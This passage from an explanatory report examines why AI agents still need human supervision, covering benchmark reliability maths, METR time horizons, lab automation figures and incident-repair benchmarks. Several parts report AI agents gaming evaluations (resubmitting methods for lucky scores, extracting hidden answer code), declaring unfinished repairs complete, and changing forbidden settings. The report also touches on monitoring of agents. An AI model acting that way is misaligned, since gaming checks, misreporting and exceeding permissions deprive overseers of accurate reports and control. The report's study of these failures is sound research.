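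For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the agents had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The benchmarks were combined with a geometric mean, so improvements of 40% and 10% on two benchmarks would give √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. If either improvement were zero, the combined score would be zero, so an agent could not succeed by exploiting one easy test.

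For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods mostly held up in simulated conversations that probed for bad behaviour, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. But the result shows how much an agent can gain from an automatic score.

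People had chosen and validated the benchmarks, which was an important part of the work. When agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

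### What the laboratories report about their own research

AI companies have published figures on how much of their own research is done by agents. The companies have better data on this than anyone else, but they select and measure it themselves.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post reports that a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An intervention might rescue a failing task or only reflect the person's change of mind, so not all of these tasks would have failed without one. But the figure leaves out tasks that failed despite human help.

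OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks with an outcome it could establish, so the success rates largely leave out work that is hard to check. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

Anthropic's index runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic placed 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. The company based these figures on internal messages and other work records. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

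People supervising at AL4 can't follow every step, because about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checks each action before it happens. Another system reviews the records afterwards and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people each week.

These percentages show who does the work, but they show little about how much faster it gets done. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its research was significantly faster with AI, but it did not yet believe that it was twice as fast. A company's estimates of its own automation also call for caution. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's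 size and framing. The new index relies on records instead of a survey, so that criticism doesn't apply to it directly.

### Does the lack of a verifier set the limit?

The two research studies bear on the rival view that AI systems need human supervision mainly where no verifier exists, and that novelty matters much less. *ARC-AGI-3* comes close to this view. It argues that current reasoning models can automate work in any field that their training covers well enough and that gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right.

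Much of the evidence suggests that AI systems do better when success is easy to check. Astra has proved new mathematical results that a proof checker accepted, and it learned unfamiliar games that recorded every win. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind published papers and confirm the results, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded at research when a program scored its work but failed when it had to judge the work itself.

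That last comparison is imperfect because the tasks also differed in novelty. Kirgis and colleagues required an original contribution. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could often use standard methods, and for sycophancy 98% of their proposals took the same approach from the literature. Chen and colleagues ran a small test that helps separate the two explanations. For two of the faults, they accepted only methods that another model rated as sufficiently novel. The agents' scores on the target benchmarks were as good as before or better. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on one fault and worse on the other. This suggests that agents with a score to guide them could find original methods that did well on the benchmarks, but the score became a less reliable sign of how those methods would do in the conversations.

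If the thesis is right, agents should also struggle with familiar work that is hard to check. One example is explaining results clearly. Models are trained on many well-written papers, but no program can reliably tell whether a reader will understand one. The reviewers gave the two agent-written papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity, even after the agents had rewritten them to be more accessible. One reviewer could not quickly tell what was important. Two papers can't establish a general weakness, and muddled research is hard to explain well, but the low scores fit the thesis.

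Other results count against it. ARC-AGI-3 registered wins just as exactly in March as in September, yet every model scored below 1% in March. By September, the models' ability to learn the games had improved, as had the memory their harnesses gave them. The Epoch AI board game is a similar case if its rules decide who wins, as in most board games. The research agents also broke the conference's nine-page limit, which a program can check by counting pages. A verifier helps little if the agent doesn't consult it or can't work out what to change.

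The strongest evidence that the lack of a check was not the only obstacle is that the research agents had critics, whose feedback helped them less than expected. The agents could send drafts to three outside reviewing tools and to another instance of the model, which saw only the finished paper. This internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither agent started again with a new approach.

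A defender of the thesis can reply that these reviews were poor verifiers. One outside tool was so lenient that it recommended accepting early drafts. The internal reviews mixed fatal flaws with trivial ones, and nobody tested whether the internal reviewer would have recognised a good paper. A verifier may also matter most during training, where a model can practise recovering from failure millions of times. If so, models are bad at abandoning a failing research project because they have had little practice with reliable feedback. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could bring quick progress if there were a reliable judge of research quality.

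AI systems also seem to be improving at work that has no exact check. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's essay, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026. The summary also says that the best model chose a better next research step than the human did 64% of the time in April, up from 51% in November. If these figures are sound, judgement is improving without a verifier. But the figures come from Claude's developer, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a language model judged success on the open-ended tasks.

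The thesis is therefore too strong as a claim about what AI systems can do. A verifier makes success much more likely, but an agent still has to learn how the task works and give up approaches that fail. The thesis is more convincing as a claim about where people are needed, because without a verifier a person has to decide whether the work is good enough. That person may also get it wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in research which is hard to supervise, both the agents and the people checking them can miss systematic errors and end up confident in a wrong result. The experts who rejected the two papers had spent months on the same questions, and few supervisors have spent that long on the questions behind the work they check.

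Running a web shop falls between these extremes. In the second slowdown, the agent could test loading times to check whether pages were fast again. But if it passed that test by undoing the pricing team's change, discounts would show up late, which was the problem the team had set out to solve. The agent could test for that too, but only if somebody had told it that showing discounts promptly mattered.

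## Why being able to do a task is different from doing it reliably

An agent that has once traced a slowdown to two conflicting changes is capable of doing so. But before leaving it alone with the web shop every night, the owner also needs to know how often it will succeed. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at the same kind of task. Unreliability on familiar work is one alternative to novelty as an explanation for why people supervise AI systems.

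### One success or every success

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is a measure of capability. The matching measure of reliability is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight independent attempts, but it has a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times.

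How failures are spread across a set of tasks also matters. One agent might succeed half the time on every task, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Always solves half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The second agent is much easier to supervise. Once its owner knows which tasks it fails, people can do those themselves and leave the rest to the agent. The first agent may fail today at a task it did correctly yesterday, so somebody has to check every job.

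Real agents fall in between. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last group, its pass^4 across all these tasks would be 35%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a similar finding for METR's data as a whole. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

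Much of the failure therefore depends on the task rather than on luck. This gives some support to the idea that certain tasks are beyond an agent, although those tasks may be long or fiddly rather than new. The web shop's owner can't easily use this finding to list the incidents that the agent always fails, because METR starts every run of a task from the same state, whereas the shop never has exactly the same incident twice.

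### Errors over many steps

A task with many steps needs very high reliability at each step. If one failed step ruins the whole task, the chance of completing 20 steps is as follows.

| Success rate per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

The calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent, as long as 99% is the success rate of each step when all the earlier ones went right. But it does assume that no failed step can be repaired, so the common objection that agents correct their own errors is a good one. An agent that mistypes a command sees an error message and tries again. Suppose it makes a mistake in 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five mistakes. Only 1% of steps then cause lasting damage, and its chance of completing 20 steps is 82% instead of 36%.

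But the agent has to notice the mistake while it can still undo it, and some kinds of work provide few signs that something has gone wrong. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields, including crystallography and music notation, in simulated workflows of 20 steps. By the end, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the other models did worse.

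Laban and colleagues found that the 25% loss over 20 steps came from a few severe errors, rather than a steady loss of about 1.4% per step. The errors built up over long interactions and nothing drew attention to them, so a person who checked a couple of steps at random could easily see nothing wrong. Editing text is among the most familiar tasks for a language model, which suggests that the problem was unreliability more than novelty. But some of the files described textile patterns or 3D objects, which are probably scarce in training data, so novelty may have played a part. Stronger models have since replaced all three of the leading ones, so the 25% figure is probably out of date.

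Dependence between steps can also lower the success rate. In the route-finding experiments, one mistake gave the model an unfamiliar input and made the next mistake more likely. Whether 0.99²⁰ is too pessimistic or too optimistic therefore depends on how often the agent repairs its errors, which may be quite different on a live service than in a document.

### How METR measures time horizons

Scoring only the finished task avoids having to guess how often an agent repairs its mistakes. METR does this when it measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The results already reflect any mistakes the agent made and repaired along the way, so the objection about self-correction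 doesn't apply to these figures.

METR hires professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate as human time increases, and finds the human time at which it crosses 50% or 80%.

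The horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. It is usually several times faster than a person at the tasks it can do. A set of 1,000 separate one-hour problems also isn't a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault.

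### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these results. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given that nothing has gone fatally wrong so far. If the hazard is constant, the probability of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where T is the 50% time horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

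To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability p, set 2^(−t/T) equal to p and solve for t:

t = T × log₂(1/p).

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. With T = 12 hours, the model gives these horizons:

- 80% success: 12 × 0.322, or about 3.9 hours
- 99% success: 12 × 0.0145 hours, or about 10 minutes
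- 99.9% success: about one minute

An agent that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a day and a half could therefore be trusted only with ten-minute tasks if its owner accepts one failure in 100. Ord calculated that if the length of task agents can complete doubles every seven months, as METR had found, they would reach 99% reliability on tasks of any given length about four years after reaching 50%. If it doubles every four months, the gap would be about two years.

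The table compares the predicted 80% horizon with METR's measurements on its original suite of tasks. tdo (2025) relays the GPT-5 figures in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

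The model works fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system when METR first published its results, but it overestimates the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 more than threefold. Some of this could be noise. *The Autonomous Frontier* gives a 95% interval of 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, and at the lower end the predicted 80% horizon would be only 35 minutes. But all three measurements fall below the prediction, which makes noise a less convincing explanation.

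### Why the prediction fails

The most likely explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty even when they take people equally long. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 20 hours. Across all tasks, the agent's 50% horizon is about 3 h 14 min and its 80% horizon is 41 minutes. A single half-life with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of just over an hour. The hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, while the easy ones keep the average success rate up at longer lengths. GPT-5 always solved a third of tasks and always failed another third, which suggests that such differences are large. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

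The hazard might also fall as a task goes on. An agent that misreads the instructions fails early, and one that gets past that point may be fairly unlikely to fail later. Zhao quotes a February 2026 post in which Ord dropped his original hypothesis and concluded that the hazard does decline within tasks.

Zhao shows that METR's curves can't settle this. The curve that METR fits has the form

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

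where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio is 0.09. The misfit therefore rules out a single half-life for all tasks, but each task could still have a half-life of its own.

If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because it is exposed to failure for two hours either way. If the hazard declines during a task, succeeding twice at the one-hour task is less likely, because the agent has to get through the early period, when the hazard is highest, twice.

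When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a declining hazard. For five leading models on the original suite, the evidence suggested a rising hazard. On the newer suite, the result depended on whether METR had timed people or estimated how long they would take. A rising hazard could mean that errors build up, or only that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Zhao worked alone, using AI assistants for much of the mathematics, and the results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

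A horizon for repeated success may be more useful to somebody who wants to rely on an agent. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If every task had a constant hazard, this length would be four times shorter, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix was the same at every length. Agents therefore repeat their successes more often than they would if hazards were constant. That fits a rising hazard, but could also happen if the runs of a task were not fully independent.

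Following agents step by step would show more directly how the hazard changes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* describes a 2026 experiment that does this over episodes of up to 20 steps. An episode ends when the agent first makes a claim instead of deferring, and the analysis lets the hazard vary from step to step.

Different results on a few tasks could also change the 80% horizons a lot. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and all three measured 80% horizons in the table lie in that range.

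Extrapolating to higher success rates is riskier still. METR (2026) gives a formula for reading any horizon off its fitted curve:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The two measurements for Claude Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58, which gives a 99% horizon of seven seconds, while the constant-hazard model gives four minutes. Neither estimate is very trustworthy. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

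### Horizons above 16 hours

At the other end of the scale, METR is running out of long tasks. To estimate an agent's time horizon, it needs both tasks that the agent solves and harder ones that it doesn't. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR (2026) had no measured human times for 26 of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours, so it estimated them. METR therefore warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Even lower values can be imprecise, and Lee notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours.

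In May 2026, METR added an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating, and METR considered none of these values reliable. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five other tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

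METR's larger update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. Some of the new tasks take people far longer than those in the old suite, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

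The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

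### Benchmark tasks and real work

Agents succeed much less often in ordinary work than their time horizons suggest. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46% of tasks in the company's own research that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

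These percentages fall slowly as tasks get longer. Under the constant-hazard model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 46% should have fallen to about 21%. Mixed difficulty would again explain the difference, although longer tasks at OpenAI may also differ in kind.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares data of this sort with METR's chart and concludes that forecasts based on the chart greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks. METR itself acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and reports that agents did worse on messier ones. It also admits that very few of its tasks punish mistakes, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*. This is a serious limitation for cases like the web shop, where a wrong command can delete orders before the agent can correct it.

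This evidence does not show that novelty causes the failures at OpenAI. Launching a training run is routine there, yet agents did it alone only 35% of the time. Missing information and unclear instructions could explain the low success rate just as well as unfamiliarity.

### How many successes show that an agent is reliable

The web shop's owner could ignore benchmarks and count the agent's results on the shop's own incidents. If the agent has never failed, the number of trials limits how high its failure rate can plausibly be. With a failure rate of f, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

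f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 300 trials without a failure, the owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At the shop's rate of 180 familiar incidents a year, collecting enough trials takes a long time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 2 months |
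| 1% or more | 299 | 20 months |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | nearly 17 years |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the owner would need roughly 470 trials instead of 300 to show a failure rate below 1%. The same arithmetic applies to METR's repeated runs, where six successes in six attempts at one task rule out only failure rates above 39% on that task.

The rule also assumes that somebody would notice a failure. An agent could build up a perfect record even if it quietly damaged a product list, as the models in the Microsoft study damaged documents, or cheated to pass the owner's tests.

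Above all, future incidents have to resemble the trials, since 300 successes on familiar incidents are almost no evidence about unfamiliar ones. If one in ten future incidents is unfamiliar and the agent fails on all of those, its overall failure rate could be as high as

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

More trials of the same kind would barely lower this figure. Earlier trials also count for less after an update to the agent, because a new model or a change to the harness can introduce faults that the old version didn't have. In the 20 months that the shop needs to collect 300 trials, its supplier would probably replace the model several times.

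## Operating live computer services

Researchers can run copies of real applications, break them on purpose and let AI agents repair them, which lets them collect trials far faster than a single web shop can. These experiments test the common explanation for why AI systems still need human supervision on the kind of work it concerns. Researchers can also see at which step a repair went wrong.

### The work of an on-call engineer

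An online service can break at any hour, so engineers take turns being on call, which means answering its alarms day and night. Their field is site reliability engineering (SRE). The work has five steps.

1. Noticing. Monitoring software raises an alert when a measurement crosses a set limit, for example when more than 10% of requests have failed for a minute. Many alerts need no response, and the engineer has to judge which ones do.
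2. Grouping alerts. One fault can set off many alerts. In the web shop's second slowdown, slow pages, late payments and refused connections might each raise their own. The engineer has to work out that they belong together, or that two unrelated faults have struck at once.
3. Diagnosis. The engineer compares logs, measurements and recent changes to find the cause. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, point out that a failure can spread through several components, so that its symptoms appear far from where it began.
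4. Repair. The engineer may undo a change, correct a setting, restart a program or add capacity.
5. Confirming recovery. It isn't enough that the alarm has gone quiet. A backlog of orders may still be waiting, or the repair may vanish the next time the database restarts.

Engineers don't always follow this order, because restoring the service is usually more urgent than understanding the fault. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 public incident reports from five large online services, including one about Gmail. In April 2022, a configuration change at Google delayed email around the world. Engineers undid the change, and service returned to normal within 65 minutes. Google later improved how it tests and releases such changes.

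### Ninety faults on a live system

*SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) contains 90 problems set in running copies of applications such as a social network and a hotel booking service. The applications run on Kubernetes, software that spreads an application's many small programs over several machines and restarts those that crash. One program simulates customers while another introduces the fault. The AI agent can read logs and measurements and change the system. It submits a written diagnosis, then makes a repair and declares it finished. Software checks the repair on the running system. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 samples.

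In results published in May, agents correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the faults and repaired 40.4% to 78.5%, depending on the agent, its model and the amount of background noise. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, correctly diagnosing and repairing the fault in 60.7% of runs without noise. Stronger models have come out since then.

Noise here means brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as another program restarting or a few requests going missing. Noise lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by 10 or 11 percentage points for three of the four combinations of agent and model, and by two points for the weakest. Clark and colleagues read the agents' records and found that the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause. Some came across evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it did not fit the disturbance they were investigating. Noise affected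 repairs less, except with one agent.

Agents could also repair faults they had misunderstood. They succeeded 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 68% to 89% after a correct one. Sometimes a standard response to a familiar symptom happened to work. In other cases the agent noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. A familiar repair can therefore sometimes fix a fault with an unfamiliar cause, as the Gmail incident also suggests.

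### From a correct diagnosis to a wrong repair

An agent can also know what is wrong and choose the wrong repair. For *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) recorded 302 incidents in a demonstration shop and asked AI systems to name the faulty service and propose a repair. The best language models, which could look up relevant material, named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a system had identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62.0% of its repairs were invalid.

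For example, a program may be unable to reach another because network address lookup has failed. An AI system can diagnose this correctly and still propose restarting the program, which leaves the lookup broken. Restarting is probably the best-known remedy in computing, so this error resembles those on the altered riddles, where a familiar answer kept systems from finding a simple one. Novelty doesn't explain the error, because the incidents covered only eight common types of fault.

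The gap is much wider than in SREGym, where 11% to 32% of correct diagnoses ended without a working repair. One likely reason is that SREGym's agents could see whether a repair had worked and try another, whereas Qi and colleagues checked a single proposal against a list of valid ones. Qi and colleagues' faults may also have been less realistic, because they were produced with Chaos Mesh, a tool that disrupts a running system from outside. Clark and colleagues object that such tools create symptoms without a defect, so strictly speaking the only fix is to switch the tool off. Qi and colleagues also tested proposals on the live shop, where 146 of one model's 302 proposals were valid and restored the service.

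### Finding the repair and still failing

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through their repairs in more detail and with newer models. Its 20 tasks run on an online shop, a business-management system and a 45-service imitation of the workplace chat program Slack. Many of the faults are ordinary, such as too few database connections, missing permissions, a database stuck in read-only mode or a queue without enough memory.

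An agent has an hour and limited permissions to repair a fault, and finishes by declaring the repair complete. Software then tests the repair, without a language model as judge. It sends fresh traffic for three minutes and compares speed and errors with those of the healthy application. It also restarts the affected service or repeats the event that triggered the fault, to see whether the repair lasts. It then checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed.

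Ten combinations of model and harness made 3,000 attempts, three at each available level of reasoning for every task. GPT-6 Astra did best at its second-highest level, passing about 64% of the time, though Fu and colleagues give figures between 60% and 65% for this configuration in different places. Across all levels, Astra passed 59% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and the weakest model passed 26%. Because there were so few tasks, the 95% interval for Astra is wide, from 43% to 74%.

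Astra had a 41% chance, averaged over the tasks, of passing the same task three times in a row. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its 59% average pass rate on a single attempt would have made that chance 21%. Its failures were therefore concentrated on certain tasks, including four that it failed on every attempt.

Each task has a reference solution, a short list of correct actions. The agents took the first correct action after a median of just 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of attempts they completed the whole list. Yet only 59% of those attempts passed, and the other 672 failed despite the complete repair.

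In about half of these 672 cases, the agent broke no rules but the service did not stay healthy during the test. Sometimes a backlog was still draining when the agent declared success. More often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that somebody had to clear up before the service could recover. In nearly all the other cases, the agent failed a safety check, often by making a further change. In 145 attempts it moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time, and in 38 it raised a connection limit past the permitted maximum after setting it correctly.

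Twelve of the tasks had more than one fault. On those, stopping halfway was almost always fatal.

| Reference solution on tasks with several faults | Attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out completely | 964 | 53% |
| Carried out in part | 595 | 2.5% |
| Not started | 220 | 0% |

Agents declared 549 of the 595 partial repairs complete.

More reasoning barely improved the pass rate. Among the eight models with five reasoning levels, it rose from 39.2% at the lowest to 43.8% at the highest, which could easily be chance, while the average cost more than doubled. Agents that spent longer on a finished repair tended to do worse. Those that declared success within two minutes of the full repair passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. Fu and colleagues found this pattern within nearly every task they could compare, so differences in task difficulty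 don't explain it. They conclude that agents should test the service under load and then leave a correct repair alone. But an agent may also take longer because it can see that something is still wrong, in which case the delay isn't causing the failure.

A small extra experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how an agent can wrongly declare success. They altered one task so that an outside process brought the fault back about once a second. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported the fault resolved. In each of those 11, it had made one test entry in the database, which happened to succeed in the short gap before the fault returned. On the unaltered task, all 17 reports were correct.

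Most of these failures fit unreliability on familiar work better than an inability to cope with novelty. Waiting for the backlog to clear after making every correct change requires no new idea, and finding a second fault doesn't normally require an unusual combination of ideas. In several tasks, the two faults were in separate programs, and the agent only had to keep looking after it had found one. The 448 failures in which agents changed a forbidden setting fit another rival explanation, that agents take actions beyond what anyone authorised. However, the checks were hidden and the instructions were minimal, so some agents may not have known the limits.

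Novelty could still explain part of the remaining 45% of attempts, in which the agent never completed the repair. In about a third of those, it took none of the correct actions. On one task, which involved a fault in the component that orders chat messages, agents carried out the full solution in 20% of attempts but passed in only about 1%. The results don't separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty here. The counts also call for some caution because two of the paper's analyses differ by nearly 90 in the number of successful attempts.

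### Sixty faults in an hour

In those tests the agent knows from the start that something is broken. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether an agent could notice faults and group alerts. Every two minutes the agent received all the alerts so far, along with its own notes, and had up to 110 seconds to act. Meanwhile, a program introduced about sixty faults in an hour and removed each after four to twelve minutes. About six faults were active at any time, with a peak of ten or eleven.

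An agent earns one third of a point for a fault if it groups the fault's alerts correctly, two thirds if it also names the cause, and a full point if it also repairs the fault in time. Its score is the average over all faults, on a scale of 100. Tian and colleagues halve the score if the agent attempts a forbidden operation. The best of ten methods scored 41.3. The table shows averages over three applications.

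| Method | Model | Alerts grouped | Cause found | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 78% | 49% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | none | 66% | 36% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 14% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 41% | 7% | 0% | 14.3 |

Tian and colleagues tested only two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which they chose to keep the cost of each run below $8. Neither was among the strongest available, so the scores don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would perform.

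Runbook uses no model, only a fixed table that assigns a standard response to each kind of alert, such as undoing the latest release when errors rise. It beat 17 of the 18 combinations of method and model. Keep-agent, which did better, also uses fixed rules to group alerts, and calls a model once every two minutes to diagnose faults and plan repairs. So retrieving known responses helped a lot in the early steps but hardly at all with repair. Across all methods, only three faults passed all three stages.

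Some agents made matters worse. Tian and colleagues measured how much customer traffic failed or was very slow. The best method reduced this amount to 77% of what it was when nobody intervened, but the worst increased it to 150%.

Overload explains much of the agents' failure to repair faults. Tian and colleagues also ran one simple agent, with Kimi K2.5, on shorter schedules. It repaired half of the faults when there were five, 18% when there were ten, and 0.6% in the full marathon. The number of faults was not the only difference, because the short runs also left each fault in place until the end, which gave the agent more time. But nothing suggests that the faults in the marathon were less familiar.

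One of the faults was simple to repair. Somebody had released a service with a faulty version label, and the remedy was to go back to the previous version. Keep-agent did this three minutes after the fault began. In another run with the same type of fault, Claude Code found the right service but tried two configuration changes and a patch before going back to the previous version. By then the fault had only two minutes left to run, and the repair came too late to count.

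### Human administrators on the same work

Tian and colleagues tested no people, and an engineer might also fail to repair a fault within minutes while five other faults are active. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both people and agents in *DBA-Bench*, a database benchmark. They argue that earlier tests lacked much of what administrators face in production, including thousands of measurements to search and several possible remedies with different drawbacks. According to Fu and colleagues, the benchmark has 106 scenarios on live databases. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of them, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

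This is the strongest evidence here that skilled people can handle problems that agents can't. It also shows that administrators could solve nearly all the scenarios with what they already knew, without inventing a method. But the results date from July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between people and agents may have narrowed. Concentrating on a test is also different from glancing at an agent's work between other tasks, as a supervisor might.

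### Familiar and unfamiliar faults

Testing whether AI systems do worse on unfamiliar problems requires comparing their results on familiar and unfamiliar faults. SREGym comes closest to this comparison. Clark and colleagues divided its 90 problems into three groups: 34 taken from older benchmarks, 43 with similar faults in other applications or components, and 13 with faults or combinations of faults that the older benchmarks lacked. The table shows how often agents both diagnosed and repaired the fault correctly when there was no background noise.

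| Agent and model | Older problems | Similar faults | New faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

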